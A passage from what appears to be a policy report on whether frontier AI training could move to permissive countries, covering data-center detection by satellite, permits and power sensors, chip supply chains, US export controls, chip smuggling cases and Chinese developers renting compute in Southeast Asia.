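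Permits provide details that images miss. Backup diesel generators pollute, so an American data center normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their total capacity often indicates the site's peak power, though less reliably for the largest AI sites, where the generators may cover only part of the load. Many other countries publish less, or nothing. In a permissive host state, outsiders may therefore have to rely on images alone.

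Chip sales can also be traced. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, some of which smugglers may have diverted. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of any secret cluster, but it is a high limit, as it exceeds the number at New Carlisle. Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't reveal where they are.

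Finally, people who work on a hidden training run could reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 publicly credited contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Those lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes interviewing cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as researchers. This method can work however little power the site uses, but it depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. It will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineers' work.

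### From fans to chips: Google's site in Omaha

Outsiders can estimate a data center's cooling capacity without entering the building. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI uses the type and size of such equipment to estimate how much heat it can remove, with a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates that the seven towers together can remove 210.5 megawatts of heat.

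A permit for the site allows a check. It gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to 4,396 watts of cooling:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by about half a percent. Epoch AI then estimates the power of the computing equipment and the number of chips:

computing power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

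number of chips = computing power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for chips not made by Nvidia, covers the other electronics each chip needs. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a site contains, so it infers them from the owner's recent acquisitions, in this case four models of Google's own AI chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, puts the whole site at 237 megawatts of computing equipment, 199,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $9 billion.

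Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for Omaha means between 169 and 332 megawatts. The chip count is less certain, because newer chips do much more computing per megawatt. But a rough count is enough to judge whether a site could do a frontier run. With 199,000 H100-equivalents, Omaha could repeat the Grok 4 run in about 74 days. If the count were wrong by a factor of 1.4, the run would take between 53 and 103 days.

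Larger mistakes happen when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated a building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. Having several independent sources makes such errors easier to catch. For Stargate Abilene in Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, which put each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

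Epoch AI estimates that its records covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026 (90% confidence interval 30% to 79%), up from 26% in March. Most of the missing sites are probably not secret. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and says it misses many below 100 megawatts. It also has trouble with Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside.

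### How small a site can satellites find?

Koopmanschap and Barten looked for the size at which each detection method stops working. For satellite images the answer depends mostly on cooling:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or chillers, out of proportion to the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
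| 100 | 0.1 MW | Air-conditioning units of a kind found on 43% of American commercial buildings |

Researchers conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that the chances of detection drop sharply below that size. The evidence for the exact threshold is thin because it comes from a single image classifier, which identified every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better than that classifier.

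Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view two years earlier. They thought that a site with 100,000 H100s (about 130 megawatts) would probably be found, but that a national government could probably hide one with 5,000 (about 6 megawatts).

A frontier run needs a site well above the line of 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of 35,000 Blackwell chips, or about 87,500 H100-equivalents, could repeat the Grok 4 run in five and a half months. A site with only 10,000 would need four years, and by then the result would be far behind the frontier. The smaller experiments that lead up to a run would be easier to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that AI research needs relatively few chips, and that chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

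Deliberate hiding makes the conclusion less secure. Koopmanschap and Barten say that investigators could not rule out a concealed site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. The 87,500 cluster is within the range, so a determined government might be able to hide it, but its options would be limited. Parshall considers a hidden site with about 20,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in two years using faster, lower-precision arithmetic than the 16-bit arithmetic used in the Grok 4 calculation. The site would use 32 megawatts. Only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity that an extra 32 megawatts might go unnoticed, and all of them are in closely documented industries such as oil refining and steel.

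None of this work gives an overall probability of finding a hidden site. Parshall does give one for random inspections, in case a developer split a run among many small sites. The calculation assumes a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's, on about 130 sites of 16 chips each, hidden among 235,000 American buildings that use enough electricity to mask one. The chance that *n* random visits find at least one of them is approximately

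1 − (1 − 130/235,000)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of detection reaches 95% after about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year for two years. That is manageable, since the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. But the calculation assumes that inspectors may enter any building and always recognize what they are looking for, which is plausible only in a country whose government wants to find the chips.

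Detection will get harder for some rules and easier for others. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so after five years a run of a given size needs about a tenth of the power. A law with a fixed limit in FLOP will therefore become harder to enforce by looking for buildings. But the compute used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continue, the power needed for a frontier run of a given length will roughly triple each year, and the sites will become more conspicuous.

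### What are the chips doing?

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as a group of buildings with AI hardware that companies may use to experiment on, train or deploy models. For many sites, it doesn't know which company is the user, let alone what that company is running. Even for Omaha, where Google owns the chips, it labels Google DeepMind's use of the site speculative. A developer could carry out a forbidden training run at a well-known site and describe it as ordinary service to customers, and satellite images wouldn't show whether that was true.

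Baker and colleagues call the step from locating a data center to knowing its use "a large leap". They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance without the others:

1. security features in the chips that record what the chips do
2. devices that tap the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
4. whistleblower programs
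5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence work

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the layers rather than one of them, partly because the images reveal so little about how a site is used. Governments could start fairly quickly on the three layers that rely on people, but how well these would work is unclear. The three technical layers need years of development and the operator's cooperation, since someone has to install the devices and protect them from tampering.

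Power sensors have made the most visible progress since then. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly, about once a second. Inference doesn't produce this pattern, because users' requests arrive at random. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a program that looks for the pattern in readings from a single meter outside the operator's control. It detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator didn't try to disguise them, and raised a false alarm for 1% of inference workloads. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it detected at least 87% of runs over a day of observation. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

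These figures come from simulated power readings, not a real data center. Some other industrial loads with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm. Measurements on real hardware also suggest that power use can reveal training, though they cover only one chip at a time. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power use of an Nvidia H200 and distinguished training from inference and from non-AI computing with 97% accuracy.

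So it may soon be possible to tell whether a site is training a model without monitoring the chips themselves, but not from outside the country. Somebody has to put a meter on the building's power supply or, as Parshall suggests, on the power lines leading to it, and the host state controls both.

### Would earlier warning have helped in medicine?

Outsiders learned of Zhang's and He Jiankui's work only after the babies had been born, in Zhang's case from his own team and in He's from a registry entry. A gigawatt AI data center, by contrast, takes about two years to build, and outsiders can watch much of the construction in satellite images before any training starts there.

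It is fairer, however, to compare a data center with a clinic. People knew about Zhang's branch in Guadalajara, but outsiders could not see which embryo the staff were transferring. A training run is hidden in much the same way. The public usually learns of it when the developer releases the model, and often never learns how much compute it took.

Regulators have fewer places to watch for a frontier training run than for an embryo transfer. Many fertility clinics could have thawed and transferred Zhang's embryo, so regulators had no reason to look at his clinic in particular. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. Most of these were not doing AI work, and only some of the rest could manage a frontier run. A government can therefore keep a list of possible sites and be fairly confident that it is nearly complete.

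### Nobody needs to hide in a permissive country

All of this assumes that someone wants to hide a training run. A host state that welcomes frontier training has no reason to conceal its data centers, and usually advertises them. Khazna issued press releases about its Ajman data center, and Epoch AI's records list Stargate UAE's planned capacity and opening dates. A strict government could follow every stage of construction abroad and still have no power to stop it.

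Images have helped change a company's behavior in at least one case, but this also required a permit that set a limit and local people willing to complain when the company exceeded it. In 2024 Memphis authorities offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site. Aerial photographs taken the following spring showed 35. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and an image from October 2025 showed 12. The NAACP still sued over xAI's turbines six months later.

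A frontier run in a permissive country would break no local rule, so local authorities would have nothing to enforce even if they had the same photographs. Baker and colleagues separate verification from enforcement for this reason. They compare AI with nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects sites and reports violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open what should happen after investigators find a violation.

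Any response would have to come from outside the host state, from someone with leverage over the project, such as the developer's home government or the countries that supply the hardware. Baker and colleagues suggest that governments use export controls to keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative countries. A supplier country that sees a data center's foundations being laid may have a year or more before the building is ready for chips, and can use that time to decide whether to license their export.

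## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and can that decide where training happens?

Frontier training also fails the second condition for relocation, that anyone can buy the inputs. A clinic can choose from many suppliers, but nearly all the chips suitable for a frontier run depend on a handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Under its export controls, the United States can also require a government license before listed chips go to a given country or user, even if the chips never enter the United States. A country that wanted to host forbidden training would therefore need an American license, smuggled chips or Chinese ones.

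### From design to data center

| Step | What happens | Dominant firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the chip's circuits in software | Nvidia (US), followed by Google and AMD (US) |
| Lithography machines | A toolmaker builds the machines that print circuits on silicon with light | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used for the finest circuits |
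| Fabrication | A factory prints and etches the chips | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers stack chips so that data reaches the processor fast enough | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) |
| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory into one unit | TSMC (Taiwan) |
| Assembly | Manufacturers build the units into servers and racks | Foxconn, Quanta and Gigabyte (Taiwan), among others |

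Assembly is the only step in making AI chips that has many competitors. Each of the other steps is dominated by one to three companies, and a buyer they refuse has nowhere else to go, except perhaps China.

An embryologist, by contrast, can buy a suitable microscope from Nikon in Japan or from Zeiss or Leica in Germany, and incubators, culture media and gene-editing reagents from many companies on several continents. A clinic needs only small quantities of these, and a second-hand microscope will do.

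Several governments have some power over this chain, but their controls would take effect at different speeds. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it already has, and the shortage would appear only when new factories failed to open. The American government controls chip licenses, and refusing one affects a data center as soon as its building is ready for hardware.

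### How a US license can cover a chip made in Taiwan

A Blackwell chip can go from TSMC's factory to a Taiwanese server maker and on to a data center in Malaysia without entering the United States. An ordinary export rule, which covers goods leaving the country, would miss it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, covers such chips with the foreign direct product rule. As the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, the rule applies to certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or of a factory whose major equipment is. In practice it works like this:

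1. TSMC makes the chip with equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.
2. Because of that equipment, US law treats the finished chip much like an American export, even though a foreign company made it abroad.
3. Anyone who sends the chip to a restricted country or buyer needs a BIS license. This includes a later owner who resells it from one foreign country to another.
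4. A company that ships without a license risks prosecution, fines and the loss of the American technology it depends on.

US export rules depend on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo have needed a license for advanced AI chips even when their data center is elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, after exporters asked.

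The fifth condition for relocation is that home law stops at the border. The rule extends home law abroad, so it removes much of the advantage of being there. An equivalent rule in medicine would give the FDA authority over any embryo made with American laboratory equipment, anywhere in the world.

### A rule about where companies could train

The most direct attempt to decide where frontier training happens was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests the rule may be "the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history". It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, and divided the world into three tiers to decide who would get one.

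Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Companies from Tier 1 countries could get chips with few restrictions. Tier 3 was China, Russia and the other countries under arms embargoes, for which BIS would refuse export licenses by default. All other countries were in Tier 2, including the Gulf states, Malaysia, Singapore, India and some EU members, such as Portugal.

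Each Tier 2 country had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and the quota comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s

A country could double its basic quota of 50,000 H100s by giving Washington certain security assurances. At 40% utilization, 50,000 H100s would take about 293 days to repeat the Grok 4 training run, and 100,000 would take about 146. The basic quota was therefore enough for a country's own research and services, but too small to keep up with frontier training. The Nusajaya site in Malaysia alone now has more than five times the quota for the entire country.

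Another exception allowed small orders of up to about 1,700 high-end chips per buyer per year. About fifty buyers together could have used it to acquire the 87,500 H100-equivalents in the smaller cluster considered earlier, although it did not let them transfer the chips to one another.

Large cloud companies from Tier 1 countries could go beyond the quotas if BIS approved them as "universal validated end users". They then had to follow limits on where they put their computing power, which BIS set out in the regulation:

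- no more than 25% outside Tier 1
- no more than 7% in any single country outside Tier 1
- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

The last limit required approved American companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) reports supporters' view that this would change little at first, since well over half the world's AI compute was already there. The limit would have mattered more as companies expanded. If AI compute keeps growing at its recent rate, a company that put every new chip abroad would reach the limit within a year.

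The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute have nearly 3 million H100-equivalents each on average. Even under the 7% limit, a company of that size could have put about 200,000 of them in a single Tier 2 country and repeated the Grok 4 training run there in 73 days.

BIS had covered this possibility by separately requiring approved companies to get its permission before training, outside Tier 1 countries, the largest closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. They also needed permission to rent out computing anywhere to a company from outside Tier 1 for training such models. The condition applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Perkins Coie describes as roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the time. Six months later, Grok 4 was trained with five times the threshold. Companies could still legally run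 finished models for users abroad. Approved companies also had to report twice a year how many chips they had in each facility, which would have given the government information that satellite images can't provide.

The rule also extended the foreign direct product principle from chips to models. If a foreign company trained a closed model above the threshold on chips covered by American controls, the model's parameters would need a license to cross a border. However, the rule's controls on models did not cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer willing to publish its model's parameters could have avoided these controls and been limited only by the number of chips it could get.

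Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that week the Trump administration dropped the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. Rhodium Group had already pointed out that the rule split the European Union's internal market and that its fixed caps could soon be out of date. BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements, but it left them in the regulations. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, still showed the 25%, 7% and 50% limits in August 2026.

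The rule is good evidence that a government can write a condition about training into a chip license, but companies never had to comply with it, so it provides no evidence that they would have.

### Megaspeed and the rack in Shanghai

Smugglers and middlemen have weakened the controls that BIS does enforce. The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that Alice Huang founded in 2023 and that became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. A joint statement from the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, and it asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang.

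Nobody has established publicly how many chips, if any, Megaspeed sent to China. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Singapore's police found no offence but warned her and barred her from returning. Investigations continue. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that she helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

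On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported evidence that Blackwell hardware had been diverted to a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. Loan documents from the data center listed the hardware. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell chips as security for a $14 million loan. Another, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed from a leasing firm owned by a city government agency.

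*Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte built the rack, based on a search for its serial number in a public warranty database. Gigabyte would not say who first bought the rack, and how it reached China is unclear. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, an earlier model that Washington restricts. Shuoyao described its dealings with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

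The rack is about the size of a very large refrigerator and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang once claimed such racks were too big to smuggle. He was wrong about one rack, but a cluster of 35,000 Blackwell chips would need 486 racks, together weighing more than 700 tonnes. The hardware in the loan documents amounts to a few hundred chips.

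### How many chips could smugglers have moved?

Prosecutions, company accounts and chip inventories give only a loose idea of how many chips have been smuggled. The two departments said in their joint statement that the government had charged 17 people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of "billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors". At New Carlisle's prices, $1 billion buys very roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, the smaller cluster's 87,500 H100-equivalents would cost about $3.5 billion. All of Megaspeed's reported $12 billion would buy about 300,000, though a large share of its equipment may never have left legitimate data centers.

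The upper limit from Koopmanschap and Barten's tracing of chip sales, about a million H100-equivalents, is higher still.

Smuggling on the alleged scale could supply enough chips for a frontier training run, but it is less clear that it could equip a frontier data center. A developer needs tens of thousands of matching chips in one place, with fast connections and replacement parts, which can be hard to assemble from hardware that has often passed through several sellers. Smuggled chips spread across dozens of separate clusters are still useful for experiments and for answering users.

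Suppliers can also react quickly once they learn that chips are being diverted. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments to Southeast Asia (GameBusiness.jp, *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業*, 2026). On 16 November, BIS had already announced a rule that requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil and restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers. But investigators opened the Megaspeed case in 2024 and Nvidia did not cut the company off until June 2025, which is long enough for a buyer to receive a great many chips.

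### The chips Washington approved for China

The US government has also chosen to allow some sales of advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200s there, which the Biden administration had restricted. The Commerce Department approved 879,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures a congressional committee released in November 2026. Companies had asked for more than 3.4 million. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it believes have Chinese military backing.

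An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so 879,000 of them would provide slightly more computing power than New Carlisle had in 2026. Tencent's share alone could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about 98 days.

Far fewer chips seem to have arrived than were approved. A Commerce official told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each received about 10,000 H200s. The same training run would take four years on that many chips. Nvidia says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

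The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) attached conditions to the approvals. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, sellers could not divert factory capacity from American customers, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. These conditions limit how much computing power China gets and protect supplies for American companies, but they don't limit what Chinese buyers may train.

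### What China can make for itself

A permissive country that the United States refused to supply could also try to buy chips from China. Huawei designs AI chips called Ascend, and the Shanghai company SMIC manufactures them. American, Dutch and Japanese controls have kept SMIC from getting extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It instead prints fine circuits with older equipment by exposing each layer several times, which produces more defects. Rhodium Group cites a *Financial Times* report that the share of SMIC's Ascend chips that work rose from 20% to 40% in about a year.

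Memory may be the harder problem. In early 2025 Huawei depended entirely on high-bandwidth memory from South Korea, and the United States had restricted exports of that memory to China the previous December. News of the planned restrictions had leaked six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to build a stockpile.

American influence over other suppliers also had limits. Japan and the Netherlands restricted spare parts and upgrades for advanced chipmaking machines in China, but they refused to stop their companies from servicing the machines already there. They argued that Chinese engineers would take over the work.

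Those details are nearly two years old, but newer evidence confirms that Chinese chips can equip a large site. Huawei's Horinger data center has the computing power of roughly 100,000 H100s, all from Huawei's own chips. In theory, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about five months if its chips achieved the same 40% utilization.

Domestic chip production gives China training capacity that no American license controls, but it doesn't yet do the same for other countries. Rhodium Group found in early 2025 that Huawei was building data centers abroad, particularly in the Middle East and North Africa, but that none had the hardware for AI. As long as Chinese developers want more chips than SMIC can make, foreign buyers have to compete with them. If output grows enough to leave a surplus for export, countries that cannot get American chips will have another supplier.

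### Delivered chips are much harder to control

An export license is most effective before the chips are delivered. Once a chip is in a foreign data center, the supplier country can't easily take it back or stop the owner from running it. It can still withhold replacements, repairs and software updates, and prosecute people it can reach.

BIS has been cautious about this. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licenses, but says that genuine data center operators do not have to stop using, storing or servicing chips they already have "until further notice". BIS evidently thinks it could order them to stop. Enforcing such an order would require the host state's help, or a penalty that the operator feared more than losing its data center.

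Fast progress at the frontier partly solves this problem for the supplier. If frontier runs keep growing at their recent rate, a cluster that can complete a frontier run in 49 days would need 245 days to complete one a year later, and more than three years to complete one the year after that. A country that stopped receiving new chips would soon fall behind.

But that calculation assumes that developers elsewhere keep making their runs larger. If the leading countries restricted frontier training and their developers obeyed, the frontier would slow or stop, and chips already in permissive countries would stay useful for much longer. Better training methods could let the same chips produce stronger models each year. The supplier would then have to keep large clusters from forming in permissive countries before the restriction began, when it would have less reason to refuse a license.

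### Would Washington use this power to limit training?

The technical case that chip controls would stop relocation is fairly strong. A frontier site needs hundreds of thousands of chips, very few companies can make them, and American law covers nearly all of those made outside China. Smuggling and Chinese production could supply some developers, but to compete with Colossus 2, a country would need far more chips than are known to have been smuggled to any one place.

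Washington's aims make the outcome much less certain. The current controls are mainly meant to keep advanced computing from China and other rivals. Because the Diffusion Rule is not being enforced, they place no general limit on American companies training very large models in friendly countries. Policy has also changed quickly. In less than two years, the government published the Diffusion Rule, abandoned it, opened H200 sales to China and then tightened licensing for Southeast Asia. The rules could change again after a developer starts building a data center but before its chips arrive.

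The United States also has commercial reasons not to control chip exports strictly. Recent licenses for the United Arab Emirates required the country to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spent on its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. If the United States refused chips to a permissive country for safety reasons, it would give up chip sales and any similar investment.

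The power to deny chips is therefore most useful if the United States is one of the countries restricting training. It would then have both a reason to stop its own companies from building abroad and the legal means to do it. If European countries restricted frontier training and the United States did not, American chip controls would do little to help them, because developers could train in Texas, where the chips already are.

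## Have developers already trained models abroad to get around a rule?

Chinese developers have rented Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia and trained models on them remotely, because the United States keeps those chips out of China. This is the closest AI has come to patients flying abroad for a treatment they can't get at home. The US government left the practice mostly alone for several years, then restricted it in November 2026.

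### Training abroad, running at home

In an early case, Chinese engineers carried hard drives of training data into Malaysian data centers and trained models there on restricted American chips, according to a June 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation described in CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix*. They rented about 300 Nvidia servers, according to Asia Times, and did not appear to have broken any law. Servers of this kind usually hold eight chips, so the engineers had perhaps 2,400. That is enough to train a useful model but not a frontier one, since 2,400 H100s would need nearly 17 years to repeat the Grok 4 training run.

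Much larger companies were soon doing the same. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. According to TechSpot, the newspaper's sources described a steady shift abroad since April 2025, when the US government tightened its controls. The companies could move within months because the data centers already existed.

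Data center professionals told the business magazine *Caijing* that many Chinese AI companies had settled on a compromise, which the industry calls 外训内推, or "train abroad, run at home" (*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, 2026). The companies train a model on Nvidia chips abroad, copy it back to China, and run it on weaker chips, which are good enough for inference.

China has a lot of computing power overall. Its industry ministry counted 2,185 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2026. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual, it equals the capacity of about 2.2 million H100s, more than OpenAI was using six months earlier. But experts told *Caijing* that the high-end clusters needed for very large models remain scarce, while cheap and mid-range computing is plentiful. Facilities across the country were on average only 71.4% full.

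### Why renting was mostly legal

American export controls developed to govern the movement of goods. Nvidia could sell chips to a Malaysian company without a license, and the company could install them in Johor. A developer in Beijing could then send its training job over the internet and download the result, without any chip going to China or any Chinese company acquiring one.

The Chinese company rented the chips instead of buying them, which mattered a great deal. A Chinese subsidiary that bought the same chips for its own building in Johor would have needed a license, because that requirement depends on where the buyer is headquartered.

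According to *Caijing*, renting could still break American law if a company on a US blacklist rented controlled chips without permission, if a customer hid behind a shell company or false documents, or if anyone shipped the hardware on to China. These cases did not include an ordinary developer renting openly.

### How much of the region's capacity serves China?

Johor has grown fastest. The data center capacity that customers have contracted there rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to Structure Research figures cited by *Caijing*. Malaysia as a whole attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centers and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, Mustaffa (2026) reports in *Sudden chill amid a boom*.

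Chinese demand accounts for a good part of this, though nobody has published an exact share. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* that the *New York Times* examined 85 large data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and found that companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them. That is about a third of the sites but not necessarily a third of the chips, and it counts a site with one Chinese customer the same as one that Chinese companies fill. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) goes further in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, saying that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market.

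Americans helped pay for the region's data centers. By the end of September 2026, Wall Street banks, hedge funds and state pension administrators had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese ties that build, supply or run them. That would cover only about a fifth of the cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, but it is still awkward for the US government, which is trying to keep computing power from China.

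American companies are large users too. Lee (2026), in *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows*, reports that Microsoft and Google are driving the next wave of AI capacity in Malaysia. Nvidia's accounts don't show how much of the demand is Chinese, because they record where Nvidia sent the bill rather than who uses the equipment. About a fifth of its $215.9 billion revenue in the year to January 2026 was billed to Singapore, but *Caijing* notes that more than 99% of the equipment billed there goes elsewhere.

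Chinese developers go to Southeast Asia for better chips, but the region also has far less data center capacity than China. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity of all kinds by the end of 2026, China more than 24, and the rest of Asia and the Pacific, including Southeast Asia, about 15 (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*).

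### Kimi K3 and the chips in Thailand

The most prominent case involves Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest American systems. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot on X of obtaining servers with GB300 chips, part of Nvidia's Blackwell line. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he added that the company "has accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models".

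Kratsios's post makes two separate claims about the chips. Somebody broke American law if Moonshot obtained restricted servers without a license, but Moonshot probably broke no export rule in force at the time if it only used chips in Thailand over a network. Kratsios did not name the Thai company involved, and his "likely" leaves open what Moonshot did with the chips. The quoted sentence refers to Moonshot's models in general, though many reports presented it as saying that the company had trained Kimi K3 in Thailand.

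Kratsios also accused Moonshot of "distilling" Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. Distilling means training one model on another's answers. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, points out that Kratsios gave no evidence that Kimi K3 contained anything from Fable 5, and that researchers disagreed about whether distillation was possible given the release dates.

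Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded when reporters asked about the accusations. Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied the next day that China opposed turning technology and trade into political weapons, but he did not say whether Moonshot had used the chips.

Moonshot has publicly disputed a different story, based on financing documents that Bloomberg found in November. According to the documents, the company rented 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in Qingyang, a city in western China, for about $65 million. Moonshot called the documents inaccurate and said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). The owner describes itself online as a drone distributor and bought the servers from a company that mainly sells liquor.

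Bloomberg estimated the price in the documents at roughly 350% above the going American rate. If such a markup is typical, it helps explain why a Chinese company would rather rent in Johor or Bangkok.

The best-known claim that a Chinese model was trained abroad concerns Kimi K3, and it is an unproven accusation qualified with the word "likely". The evidence about Alibaba and ByteDance is better because it comes from people with direct knowledge of the arrangements, though they were also anonymous. It is reasonable to conclude that leading Chinese developers have trained important models in Southeast Asia.

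### Washington's slow response

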